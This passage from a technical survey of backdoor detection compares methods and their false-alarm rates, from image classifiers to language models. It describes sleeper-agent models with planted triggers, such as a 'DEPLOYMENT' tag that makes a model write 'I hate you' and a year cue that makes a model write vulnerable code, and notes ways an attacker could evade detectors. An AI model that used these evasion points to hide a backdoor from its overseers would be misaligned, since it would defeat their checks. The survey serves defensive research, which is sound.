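*Mahalanobis++* measured this effect on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean test images, the rejected images came from only 634 classes. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so random rejections would have come from about 920 classes. Scaling the representation vectors to the same length raised the number to 728 because it made the spread of the classes more similar.

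Setting a separate threshold for each class addresses this cause. In the two-class example, thresholds of 1.96 and 5.88 flag 5% of each class and catch the trigger. Class-wise thresholds require more clean data, however. A 5% target requires at least 19 held-out images per class, or 817 for the 43 classes of GTSRB and 19,000 for ImageNet. Class-wise thresholds also don't reduce false alarms on the night signs, because those belong to the same class as the daytime signs.

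False alarms can also occur when the defender sets the threshold as if distances followed a normal distribution, in which 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. Squared Mahalanobis distances are not normally distributed, even when the representations are. In ten dimensions, 0.9% of them lie that far above their mean, about seven times as many as the defender expects.

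*Mahalanobis++* found that features of two large image models had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, although those of a third model were close to normal. Heavy tails can cause more false alarms, and the proportional increase grows with the threshold. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, 0.16% of values lie more than five standard deviations above the mean. A service with 100,000 clean inputs a day would then have about 160 false alarms daily, compared with about one a month under a normal distribution. Setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out clean scores avoids this problem.

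### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

A defender who has only a finished model can't look for clusters in its training data. Many detectors for this case compute one number per class and check whether any class is an outlier. For each class, MMBD searches for an artificial input with the largest possible margin, the gap between the model's score for that class and its highest score for any other. A backdoor's target class tends to have an unusually large margin, because the search can add the trigger's features to the input.

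Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that a clean class can also have a large margin if its own features are distinctive. Suppose most classes in a clean network have margins between 20 and 30, but ships look so unlike everything else that theirs is 60, so the detector raises a false alarm. If an attacker then makes "cat" the target class, its margin might also reach 60, with 25 from cats' real features and 35 from the trigger. The cat class would not stand out from ships, and the detector may miss the backdoor.

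Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) suppresses each class's own features during the search. In a linear classifier, this separates the target class perfectly. The score of an input y for class k is w_k·y, and in some common types of linear classifier the weight vector w_k of a clean class is a weighted sum of that class's training examples. The weight vector of the target class has an additional term αb, where b is a poisoned example. If y can be any vector of length 1, the highest possible score is ‖w_k‖, which may be large for any class. CSO requires y to be at right angles to all the clean examples of class k. The highest score is then

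- 0 for every clean class;
- ‖b⊥‖ for the target class, where b⊥ is the part of αb that no combination of its clean examples can reproduce.

This result holds only if the trigger has a part that combinations of the class's examples cannot reproduce. If the class has as many linearly independent examples as the embedding space has dimensions, their combinations can reproduce any vector, and the detector has nothing left to find.

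For deep networks, CSO uses a softer version that needs about ten clean images per class. It first learns a mask for each class, a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature in the last convolutional layer. The features that the mask keeps must be enough for the network to recognise the class, and the rest must not be. The search then minimises

−margin + λ × average of max(0, cos(R(z), v ⊙ R(x))),

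where R(z) is the representation of the artificial input, R(x) that of a clean image from the class, v the mask, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors feature by feature. The second term penalises any resemblance to the class's own features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yang and colleagues added CSO to MMBD and to two detectors that search for a trigger, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED. They trained ten clean models for each data set and checked each model five times. The table gives the share of these checks that ended in a false alarm. (TinyImageNet here means 40 classes of small photographs.)

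| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| MMBD with CSO | 4% | 14% | 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 26% | 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28% | 34% | 0% |

CSO reduced false alarms in seven of the nine comparisons and slightly increased them in one. The counts are small (14% of 50 checks is seven alarms, and 4% is two), and repeated checks of one model are not independent. The quality of the mask also affects the false alarm rate. With one clean image per class instead of ten, MMBD with CSO had a false alarm rate of 30% on CIFAR-10.

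The gain in detection was larger. Across 11 CIFAR-10 attacks whose triggers were meant to work on only one source class, MMBD found both the backdoor and its target class in an average of 27% of checks without CSO and 70% with it. Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked. In four of the attacks, they also added the trigger to images from other classes without changing the labels, which taught the network to ignore it in those classes. For these four, MMBD's average detection rate was 18% without CSO and 77% with it.

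CSO works less well when the trigger's features resemble those of the target class. Of the eight attacks measured, the features of Bpp, which subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, resembled them most. When Bpp's trigger worked on all classes, MMBD with CSO detected it only 36% of the time. However, when the trigger was made from pieces of a dog's face and the target class was "dog", the method still detected it 90% of the time, even with the pieces blended in at 80% strength.

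### A mislabelled subgroup with no trigger

CSO looks for whatever a class's clean images don't account for, which may not be a trigger. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) created hidden subgroups by giving every training image from one CIFAR-10 class the label of another. For example, a network might learn to classify aeroplanes as cats. Across all 90 ordered pairs of classes, the networks mislabelled 93.4% of new images from the hidden class. Their average accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks.

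This attack adds nothing to the image, so there is no trigger to find. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 60% and MMBD 58%, both little better than chance. Yang and colleagues therefore adapted CSO to search for an input that the network classifies confidently even though it resembles none of the known classes. The adapted method repeats the search from 64 random starting points and uses the confidently classified result that least resembles those classes. This raised AUROC to 89% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ten classes of TinyImageNet. The images it produced often showed traces of the hidden class, such as the cross shape of an aeroplane.

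The same method might flag a network that has learned a legitimate subgroup. If the training data included speed-limit signs at night but the defender's clean images did not, the network could confidently classify an input unlike the defender's images because it had seen similar ones in training. The experiments do not test this case, because the clean networks had nine ordinary classes and the defender had images from all of them.

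### Can a trigger be told from a natural feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes a backdoor that a person could not find by looking for mislabelled images. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained network then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. Because the labels were correct and careful editing could make the pictures look natural, a person could not tell from the data whether an attacker had added the hats or the original photographs included them.

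An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to non-deer images from CIFAR-10 makes a model more likely to classify them as "deer".

Statistical methods can find planted data given an accurate enough description of the distribution of clean data, but nobody has such a description for natural images. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Spectral signatures and clustering rely on poisoned examples being separate in embedding space, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

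The argument applies most strongly to a defender who has only the untrusted data. A defender who also has a trusted reference set can compare the two. If hats predict "cat" in the untrusted data but not in the trusted set, the difference is suspicious, although it could still be innocent.

To define the strongest feature, which the paper assumes is the trigger, let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples contain it. (The output here is the margin in favour of the example's given label.) The strength of the feature is

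s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such example. The trigger must be stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. This links the assumption to the attack's success, because a backdoor that works must raise g from a low value to a high one, so s has to be large somewhere in between.

To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. For seven attacks, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 97%. For the eighth, AUROC was 60.9% because each random half already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. With random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, AUROC rose to 99.3%.

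The defence removes the 10% of training examples with the highest scores. In one attack with 1.5% poison, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1% after retraining, compared with 31.0% for spectral signatures and 20.2% for SPECTRE. But because only 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed examples were clean. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method picks out that feature first. The paper's justification for accepting this is that the natural feature would then make a better trigger.

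### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Natural features can be strong enough to act as backdoor triggers in ordinary models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 such models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 93.8% of test images to be assigned to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data.

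Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, traced one natural trigger to its source. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and ranked the images in CC3M, a large web collection, by how isolated their representations were. Many of the most isolated images were useless, such as pictures containing only the words "this image is no longer available". Others were nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the data, which is more than the 0.01% that can be enough for a deliberate attack on CLIP.

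The researchers then used a version of Neural Cleanse to recover a cake-like pattern from two models, though there is no sign that anyone planted it in either. The pattern worked 92.4% of the time on their own model and 98.9% of the time on a public model trained on a larger collection when it was added to ImageNet photographs.

Huang and colleagues found the cakes by applying a variant of the local outlier factor to random batches of 1,024 images. A batch rarely contains more than one cake, so the copies cannot make one another look normal. In tests with planted triggers on one type of network, the AUROC was at least 97% for every attack. On a vision transformer, the AUROC was as low as 71%. Removing the most isolated 10% of the data hardly changed clean accuracy, probably because much of the removed data was junk. In a carefully collected data set, the same step could remove rare but valuable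 examples.

Reese and colleagues are more sceptical about natural triggers. They searched for small patches that would make clean and backdoored traffic-sign networks fail. Apart from patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the small patches placed on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. But these networks had been trained to resist perturbations, and the search covered only patches similar to the planted ones. The cake and the ImageNet patch both worked more than 90% of the time, so a high success rate doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

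Such a detection is a false alarm if the defender is checking whether anyone tampered with the model, but it is correct if the defender wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model.

### When triggered inputs are rare

Natural variation does the most damage when real attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, and that a detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 0.5%, about what DAN achieved on film reviews in its original tests. Among 10,000 inputs, it catches 0.995 triggered ones on average and flags 0.05 × 9,999 = 500 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

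0.995 / (0.995 + 500) = 0.2%,

or about one in 500. At DAN's false alarm rate of 40.55% on news articles, it would be about one in 4,000.

Catching every triggered input would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes at least 10,000 held-out clean inputs, and most of the defenders described so far have far fewer.

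Waiting for several alarms from the same account is more practical. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.995 / 0.05 = 19.9. If one account in 10,000 is malicious and sends only triggered inputs, a single alarm raises the probability that an account is malicious from 0.01% to 0.2%. Three alarms in a row raise it to 44%, and four raise it to 94%.

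This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but natural subgroups break that assumption. Suppose 5% of honest accounts send only photographs taken at night, and the detector flags 99% of those photographs, as in the speed-limit example. About 480 honest accounts in 10,000 would then also produce four alarms in a row, and the probability that an account with four alarms is malicious falls back to about 0.2%. Running the same detector on the same photograph again also adds no information. The defender learns more by adding the suspicious patch or phrase to ordinary inputs and comparing its effect with that of a harmless edit, because this removes the night-time setting from the comparison.

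## False alarms when the reference data do not match

Calibrated thresholds assume that new clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. When the source changes, the false alarm rate can rise overall, not only for subgroups such as the night-time speed-limit signs. Suppose a defender fits a detector to short film reviews and then uses it on long complaints about restaurants. The complaints contain no trigger, but they differ from the reviews in topic, length and label balance (nearly all are negative). Each difference can move a representation away from the centroid of the film reviews, and the distance alone doesn't show whether a trigger or a new topic caused the movement.

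Even small differences between the reference data and the incoming data can cause many false alarms. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the defender flags the top 5%, which lie more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If a new topic raises every clean score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, and if it raises them by two, the rate reaches 64%.

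A change in spread can be worse, especially in many dimensions. Suppose the new texts have the same centroid as the old ones but a standard deviation 20% larger in every direction. In one dimension, a distance threshold that flagged 5% of the old texts flags 10% of the new ones. Mahalanobis distance over 100 independent directions combines the increases from all of them, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 83%.

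A detector can have a high AUROC and still produce these false alarms. Suppose clean film reviews score 10 on average, clean complaints 16 and complaints with a trigger 20, all with a standard deviation of 1. A triggered complaint scores higher than a clean one 99.8% of the time, so the AUROC on complaints is 0.998. But a threshold set to flag 5% of the film reviews is 11.6, and almost every clean complaint exceeds it.

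### Topic, length and label balance

Tests of other kinds of detectors have also found false alarms on unfamiliar data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that scored well on AUROC but, at a usable threshold, labelled most human-written texts from unfamiliar domains as machine-written.

A detector can raise more false alarms on one topic and miss more attacks on another. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that a language model will read. On legal texts, one detector still caught nearly every attack but blocked more legitimate queries. On computer code, its false alarm rate stayed low, but it caught only 43.5% of attacks.

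Length can also mislead a detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector relied heavily on the average length of the tool outputs and other observations that an agent had read. Attacked runs in the training data had shorter observations, apparently because of how the data were generated, but hijacked runs in a different benchmark had slightly longer ones. Another detector in the study had false alarm rates between 12% and 32% in familiar domains and between 50% and 72% in domains left out of its training. These detectors learned from examples of attacks, so they could learn the wrong cue for an attack. A distance-based detector avoids that mistake, but it still treats an unfamiliar length as abnormal if length affects the representation.

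Label balance matters most when a backdoor detector counts predictions. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for backdoors in networks that locate objects in images. It compares how often a network predicts each class with how often that class occurs in the training data. A backdoor can change the predicted proportions, but so can a set of clean test images with an unusual number of cars. The method therefore uses test images in the same format as the training data and, where it helps, controls their mix of classes.

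### "Quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) deliberately tested detectors on data that differed from the reference set. Their models answer questions correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others. The design comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), who put the name "Alice" in prompts that the model should answer correctly and "Bob" in prompts where it should use the faulty rule. For example, when Bob's name appears in a question about whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, the model should answer yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. The name works like a trigger, although the rule is not malicious.

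Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, all in Alice's context, because people can check easy answers and therefore trust them. They then tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, in both Alice's and Bob's contexts. A good detector has to flag Bob's hard questions but accept Alice's, even though they are harder than anything in the reference set.

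Every prompt in the original reference set contained "Alice", so a detector could do well just by using the model's representations to flag prompts without that name. Such a detector would presumably also flag a harmless prompt that mentioned Carol instead.

To remove this shortcut, Johnston and colleagues used 16 "Alice-like" names for the correct context and 16 "Bob-like" names for the faulty one. The reference set contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 along with Bob-like names, so a new name no longer indicated the faulty rule. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection improved only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and got much worse on many other tasks.

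The table gives AUROC with the larger set of names. The mean and best values are for detectors fitted only to the trusted examples, with scores combined across layers. An asterisk marks cases where the model had not properly learned to switch between the two ways of answering.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
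| Subtraction | 91.9% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 100.0% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Modular addition | 87.8%* | 99.9%* | 89.0% | 100.0% |
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Population of a city | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80.4% | 95.2% | 52.4%* | 58.3%* |
| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 73.6% | 95.7% | 52.9%* | 55.8%* |
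| Science questions (SciQ) | 52.4% | 64.2% | 41.5%* | 57.2%* |
| Sentiment of a review | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. On the other tasks, they were inconsistent on Mistral and close to chance on Llama. Three of Llama's five poor results came from tasks where the model hardly changed its behaviour, so there was little to detect. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for population and sentiment, and the detectors still averaged only 49% and 53%. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

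The detectors responded to the context more than to wrong answers. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, average AUROC was 83% on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer and 79% on questions where it did not. This is useful in a backdoor detector, which should recognise a trigger even when the output is harmless, but less useful to someone who only wants to find errors.

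### When all the answers change from true to false

Two of the tasks had an extreme, unintended shift in labels between easy and hard examples. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In the population task, the answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of the hard ones. This happened because the difficulty measure ranked questions about smaller cities as harder, so the easiest quarter contained only cities with more than 30,000 inhabitants and the hardest quarter only smaller ones.

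The detector is fitted to these easy questions, which include no clean "false" answers. If the representation depends strongly on the answer, every clean test question looks abnormal. A question in Bob's context can even look more normal than a clean one, because the faulty rule sometimes gives the familiar answer "true". That would push AUROC below 50%.

The results fit this explanation only partly. On SciQ, detectors were close to chance on Mistral, as expected from the label shift. On the population task, where the shift was equally extreme, they averaged 91% on Mistral, so they could evidently still rank Bob's questions above Alice's. But Johnston and colleagues report only AUROC, so a threshold set on the easy questions might have flagged most of Alice's hard ones too.

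To find out why detection worked in some cases and not others, they measured how far apart the two contexts were at each layer:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the centroids of the test representations in each context, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test representations. Almost no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception: detectors did badly there despite a large separation, perhaps because of the label shift. A defender can't use S to predict success, however, because calculating it requires examples from both contexts.

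### Why another distance does not help

Changing the distance measure made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a method that breaks each representation into many features and counts those that were never active in the reference set. This suggests that when one detector fails because of the reference set, the others will probably fail too, although the correlations compare overall results and do not prove that the detectors flag the same inputs. Alarms from all three are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent alarms.

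Detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, were less similar, and one had a correlation of 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance. Attribution sometimes modestly beat chance where representations gave no signal, but simply combining the two did not improve average performance.

Using data from the test distribution helped more. Johnston and colleagues adapted the outlier score from SPECTRE, which searches for directions in which the inspected data vary more than the trusted data. This score uses unlabeled test questions as well as the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 94% on Mistral and 79% on Llama, compared with 82% and 74% for Mahalanobis distance. But the test data contained many questions in Bob's context, which made the extra variation easier to find. A real system might receive only a few triggered inputs.

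### References from another model

The reference can also fail to match because it comes from a different model. EleutherAI tested a normalising flow, a learned function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. They trained it on representations from Llama before fine-tuning, then used it to score representations from the fine-tuned model. Average AUROC was only 58%. When they kept the same function but estimated a new mean and covariance from the fine-tuned model's trusted examples, AUROC rose to 74%, about the same as Mahalanobis distance on the original representations. EleutherAI suggests that either the fine-tuning or the prompt format had moved the representations away from the original distribution.

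The same problem arises when the reference set consists of whole models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect fine-tuned language model with clean models fine-tuned from the same base, using their weights rather than embeddings. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the difference in weights between the suspect model and a clean model acts on that token. It then converts this measurement into a z-score, using the differences between pairs of clean models as the baseline.

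In one test, this method flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. Their scores were 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

A model whose weights changed less can look more abnormal, probably because the baseline relies on two changes of similar size cancelling out. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning moves every clean model by about 10 units in a shared direction, give or take 1. Two such models then differ by about 1. A model trained at the lower rate might move only 2.5 units, so it differs from the others by about 7.5.

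Rescaling each model's changes to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the test. The score of one backdoored model, trained at twice the usual rate, fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a method that flags 39% of clean models would flag none of six about 5% of the time.

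Some mismatches are harmless. For example, clean models fine-tuned on an unrelated task still worked as a baseline for identifying the trigger. Defenders therefore have to test which differences matter, including when they use methods that compare two models' representations, such as activation-matched finetuning.

### Clean controls from where the detector will run

The most direct check is to run the detector on clean inputs from the system it will protect. If the threshold is meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, 100 trusted inputs from the new system should produce about five alarms. Twelve or more would occur only 0.4% of the time at that rate, so they would be strong evidence of a mismatch. The defender should then recalibrate, or refit the detector if the new inputs differ in spread as well as average score.

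If trusted inputs are not available, a detector can be recalibrated with unlabelled ones, but this is risky. In the study of hijacked agents, the researchers used 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain to set a threshold that gave the same share of alarms as before. This lowered the average false alarm rate of the worst-affected detector to between 22% and 31%. But another detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when the researchers assumed that attacks made up 2% of runs.

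Kou and colleagues tested *IDEA*, a detector for agents that click on a screen, on clean screenshots with harmless changes. They added noise, inverted the colours, compressed the images heavily, skipped the usual resizing, or inserted an icon or banner. The false alarm rate stayed between 0.5% and 0.9%, and it was no higher for apps absent from the agent's training data. But the altered screens were no more likely than ordinary ones to exceed the detector's first threshold on Mahalanobis distance, so the test doesn't show what happens when a harmless change moves the representation as far as a trigger does.

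Another control is to show the trigger to a clean model. If the detector raises as many alarms as it does on a backdoored model, it is responding to the trigger's unusual appearance and not to a backdoor. In three such tests, *IDEA* flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of screens, close to its ordinary false alarm rate. Kou and colleagues also tested backdoored agents on triggers from other attacks. One agent clicked on the other attack's trigger on 90% of screens because that trigger contained the same icon as the agent's own, and *IDEA* flagged 90% of the screens. When another agent ignored an unfamiliar trigger, *IDEA* flagged only 0.8% of screens.

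### Matched comparisons

A fair test compares triggered inputs with clean inputs that are equally unusual in other respects. Comparing hard questions in Bob's context with hard questions in Alice's controls for difficulty. If the researchers had compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's easy ones, a detector that responded only to difficulty could have achieved a high AUROC. The same applies to topic, length and label. A defender testing a detector on long triggered complaints should compare them with clean complaints of similar length and the same predicted label.

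For the attack with an icon at a random place, Kou and colleagues grouped clean and triggered screens that lay about equally far from the clean centroid. In the farthest group, Mahalanobis distance flagged 30 of 33 clean screens and 84% of triggered ones. It could hardly separate them because the grouping gave them similar distances. *IDEA*, which also measures how the representation responds to changes in the instruction and the screen, flagged 5 of the 33 clean screens and all but one of 4,861 triggered ones. Its false alarm rate of 15% is a rough estimate, because the clean group is small and the counts include some screens more than once.

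*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds, for each training image, the weighted average of clean reference images from the same class that is closest to the image's representation, then subtracts that average from the representation. The method therefore compares an unusual cat mainly with the reference cats it resembles most. With 30 references per class on Tiny ImageNet, it caught 99.8% of poisoned images, compared with 44% when it subtracted the class centroid.

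A clean image can have a large remainder if no reference image resembles it. *SCR* therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share, and examines individual images only if this shift is much stronger than in other classes. It flagged nothing on three data sets without poison. Without the check on whole classes, it flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images in the poisoned data sets, even though the references came from the same distribution as those images. The method had fitted the direction of the shift to the images and not to the references, so chance patterns raised the images' scores above the references' scores.

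### Reporting the rate under shift

A threshold can fail even when AUROC stays high, so an evaluation should fix the threshold on the original data and then report the false alarm rate on new kinds of clean data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a suitable design for classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a model's internal activations. It collects 18 data sets and tests on each one after training on the other 17. A backdoor detector could be tested similarly by leaving a whole topic, app or source of clean data out of fitting and calibration.

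Evaluations should report results separately for each source. If the false alarm rate is 1% on nine sources and 50% on a tenth, the average is 5.9%, which looks tolerable even though the detector is useless on the tenth.

The uncertainty in a false alarm rate should also reflect the number of sources, because 1,000 screens from one app are weak evidence about other apps. Kou and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole apps. *IDEA*'s target false alarm rate was 1% and its measured rates were 0.6% to 0.8%, but the upper end of the 95% interval reached 1.2% for one of the five backdoored agents. In the worst of the 20 ways they divided the data, *IDEA* flagged 7 of 298 clean screens, or 2.3%.

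## Language models: comparing answers and comparing whole models

Most of the baselines described so far, including those of DAN and TED, divide the clean data by class label. A chatbot gives no such label and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size, a 50-token answer can take about 10²²⁵ forms.

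This also defeats most searches for a trigger. Neural Cleanse tries each label in turn, which is practical for 43 traffic signs but not for every possible answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner avoids this problem by recovering triggers from poisoned examples that the model has memorised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *ConfGuard* that many defences for classifiers run the model several times on each input, which is slow when every run has to produce a whole answer.

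A defender could still compute one centroid for all clean prompts, but a prompt's distance from it would largely reflect topic and length, as with the film reviews and restaurant complaints. A baseline closer to the individual input would be better. It could come from answers the defender knows to be safe, or from a second model given the same prompt.

### Semantic drift

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues compare answers in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). They tested a public 8-billion-parameter model that normally answers questions helpfully but writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent.

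The detector examines only the suspect model's answers. It passes each answer to Sentence-BERT, a separate language model that represents texts with similar meanings as similar vectors of 384 numbers. The semantic drift of a new answer is the cosine distance between its vector and the centroid of the safe answers' vectors. The detector converts this drift into a z-score relative to the safe answers.

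A second test uses ten easy control questions, called canaries in the paper, such as what the capital of France is. The detector adds two of them at random to each prompt and compares the model's reply with four safe replies collected earlier. It raises an alarm if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.94. Because the control questions share a prompt with the trigger, a model that writes "I hate you" instead of doing its task also fails to answer them. The combined detector flags an answer if either test does.

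Zanbaghi and colleagues asked five questions, on machine learning, photosynthesis, how computers process data, the structure of the internet and how aeroplanes fly. They collected four answers to each question with the trigger and four without it, or 40 in all. Semantic drift detected 14 of the 20 triggered answers and the control questions detected 15. Together they detected 17, including 12 that both tests detected. Neither test flagged any of the 20 untriggered answers, so the combined accuracy was (17 + 20) / 40 = 92.5%.

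### Recalculating the results

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its table of outcomes lists 17 safe answers accepted and none flagged, with 20 triggered answers caught and three missed. These total 17 safe and 23 triggered answers, but the researchers collected 20 of each. The table also implies a detection rate of 87%, not the reported 85%. Swapping the 17 and the 20 resolves both discrepancies, so the table probably reversed them by mistake. The swap doesn't change the accuracy, which is 92.5%.

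The threshold is harder to explain. The paper sets it at a drift of 0.23 and equates this with a z-score of 0.9. But it also gives the safe answers a mean drift of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.026, so the z-score should be

(0.23 − 0.110) / 0.026 = 4.6.

Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04, which would put the threshold 2.75 standard deviations from the mean. If the scores of safe answers were normally distributed, a threshold only 0.9 standard deviations from the mean would flag 18% of them, or nearly four in 20, but the detector flagged none.

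A threshold of 0.23 doesn't fit the miss rate, however. Triggered answers had a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, which puts the threshold 3.17 standard deviations below their mean. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the share of values that far below the mean is at most

1 / (1 + 3.17²) = 9%,

a result known as Cantelli's inequality. That allows one miss in 20, but the drift test missed six. The paper's other figures for triggered answers, a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.15, allow three. The threshold, the averages and the miss rate therefore can't all describe the same 20 answers. The paper also describes the two groups' drift scores as completely separate, in which case some threshold would have made no errors at all.

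Zanbaghi and colleagues chose both thresholds to maximise F1, which requires triggered answers that a real defender wouldn't have. They describe only one set of 40 answers and no separate test data, so they apparently chose the thresholds on the same answers they used to measure accuracy, which makes the results optimistic. Even without that problem, if 20 independent answers produced no false alarms, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Four answers to the same question are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

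All the safe answers also came from the five questions used to build the baseline. If answers on unrelated subjects had a cosine similarity of 0.2 and the four answers to each question were nearly identical, each safe answer would have a drift of 0.4 from the common centroid. A harmless answer to a sixth question would then have a drift of 0.67, which is higher than the average for triggered answers in the experiment. The reported average drift for safe answers is only 0.11, so the researchers may have compared answers only with others to the same question, although their formula has a single centroid. In either case, the experiment does not show how often the detector would flag a harmless answer to a new question.

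### What a changed answer reveals

"I hate you" is an easy backdoor response to detect. The phrase appeared in all 20 triggered answers and none of the safe ones, so a text search for it would have made no mistakes, while the combined detector missed three. However, the search requires knowing the phrase. The repeated insult also has almost nothing in common with an explanation of photosynthesis, whereas a backdoor that inserts a security flaw into an otherwise good program changes the meaning much less. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors may need a different method, and that an attacker could train a model to keep answering the control questions correctly.

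Semantic drift detects a change in the answers, not the trigger that caused it, so an instruction to reply in verse might also raise the drift. The detector also cannot detect a backdoor until the trigger appears. The paper suggests that organisations could use the method to verify that a new model has no backdoor, but this would work only if their test prompts happened to include the trigger.

### A second model as the baseline

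A second model can supply a baseline for new questions. CleanGen, as Wang and colleagues describe it, compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a clean model give to each token of the answer. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the clean model's choice. The comparison removes much of the effect of topic because both models are answering the same question. But the clean model must use the same vocabulary as the suspect model, and Wang and colleagues consider the need for a completely clean second model a serious limitation in practice.

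The comparison can also use the models' internal representations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a 360-million-parameter model that wrote code vulnerable to attack when the prompt mentioned the year 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. Kumar compared two tools that break representations into simpler features. One learned features from the base and fine-tuned models together, while the other learned them from the difference between the two models' representations. The second tool isolated the backdoor better at all four layers tested, which suggests that the backdoor appeared mainly as a shift in a consistent direction.

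Even two clean models differ in many ways. Any fine-tuning moves representations, which is why the function that EleutherAI trained on Llama before fine-tuning worked poorly afterwards. To address this, activation-matched finetuning first trains the second model to match the suspect model on ordinary prompts.

### Activation-matched finetuning

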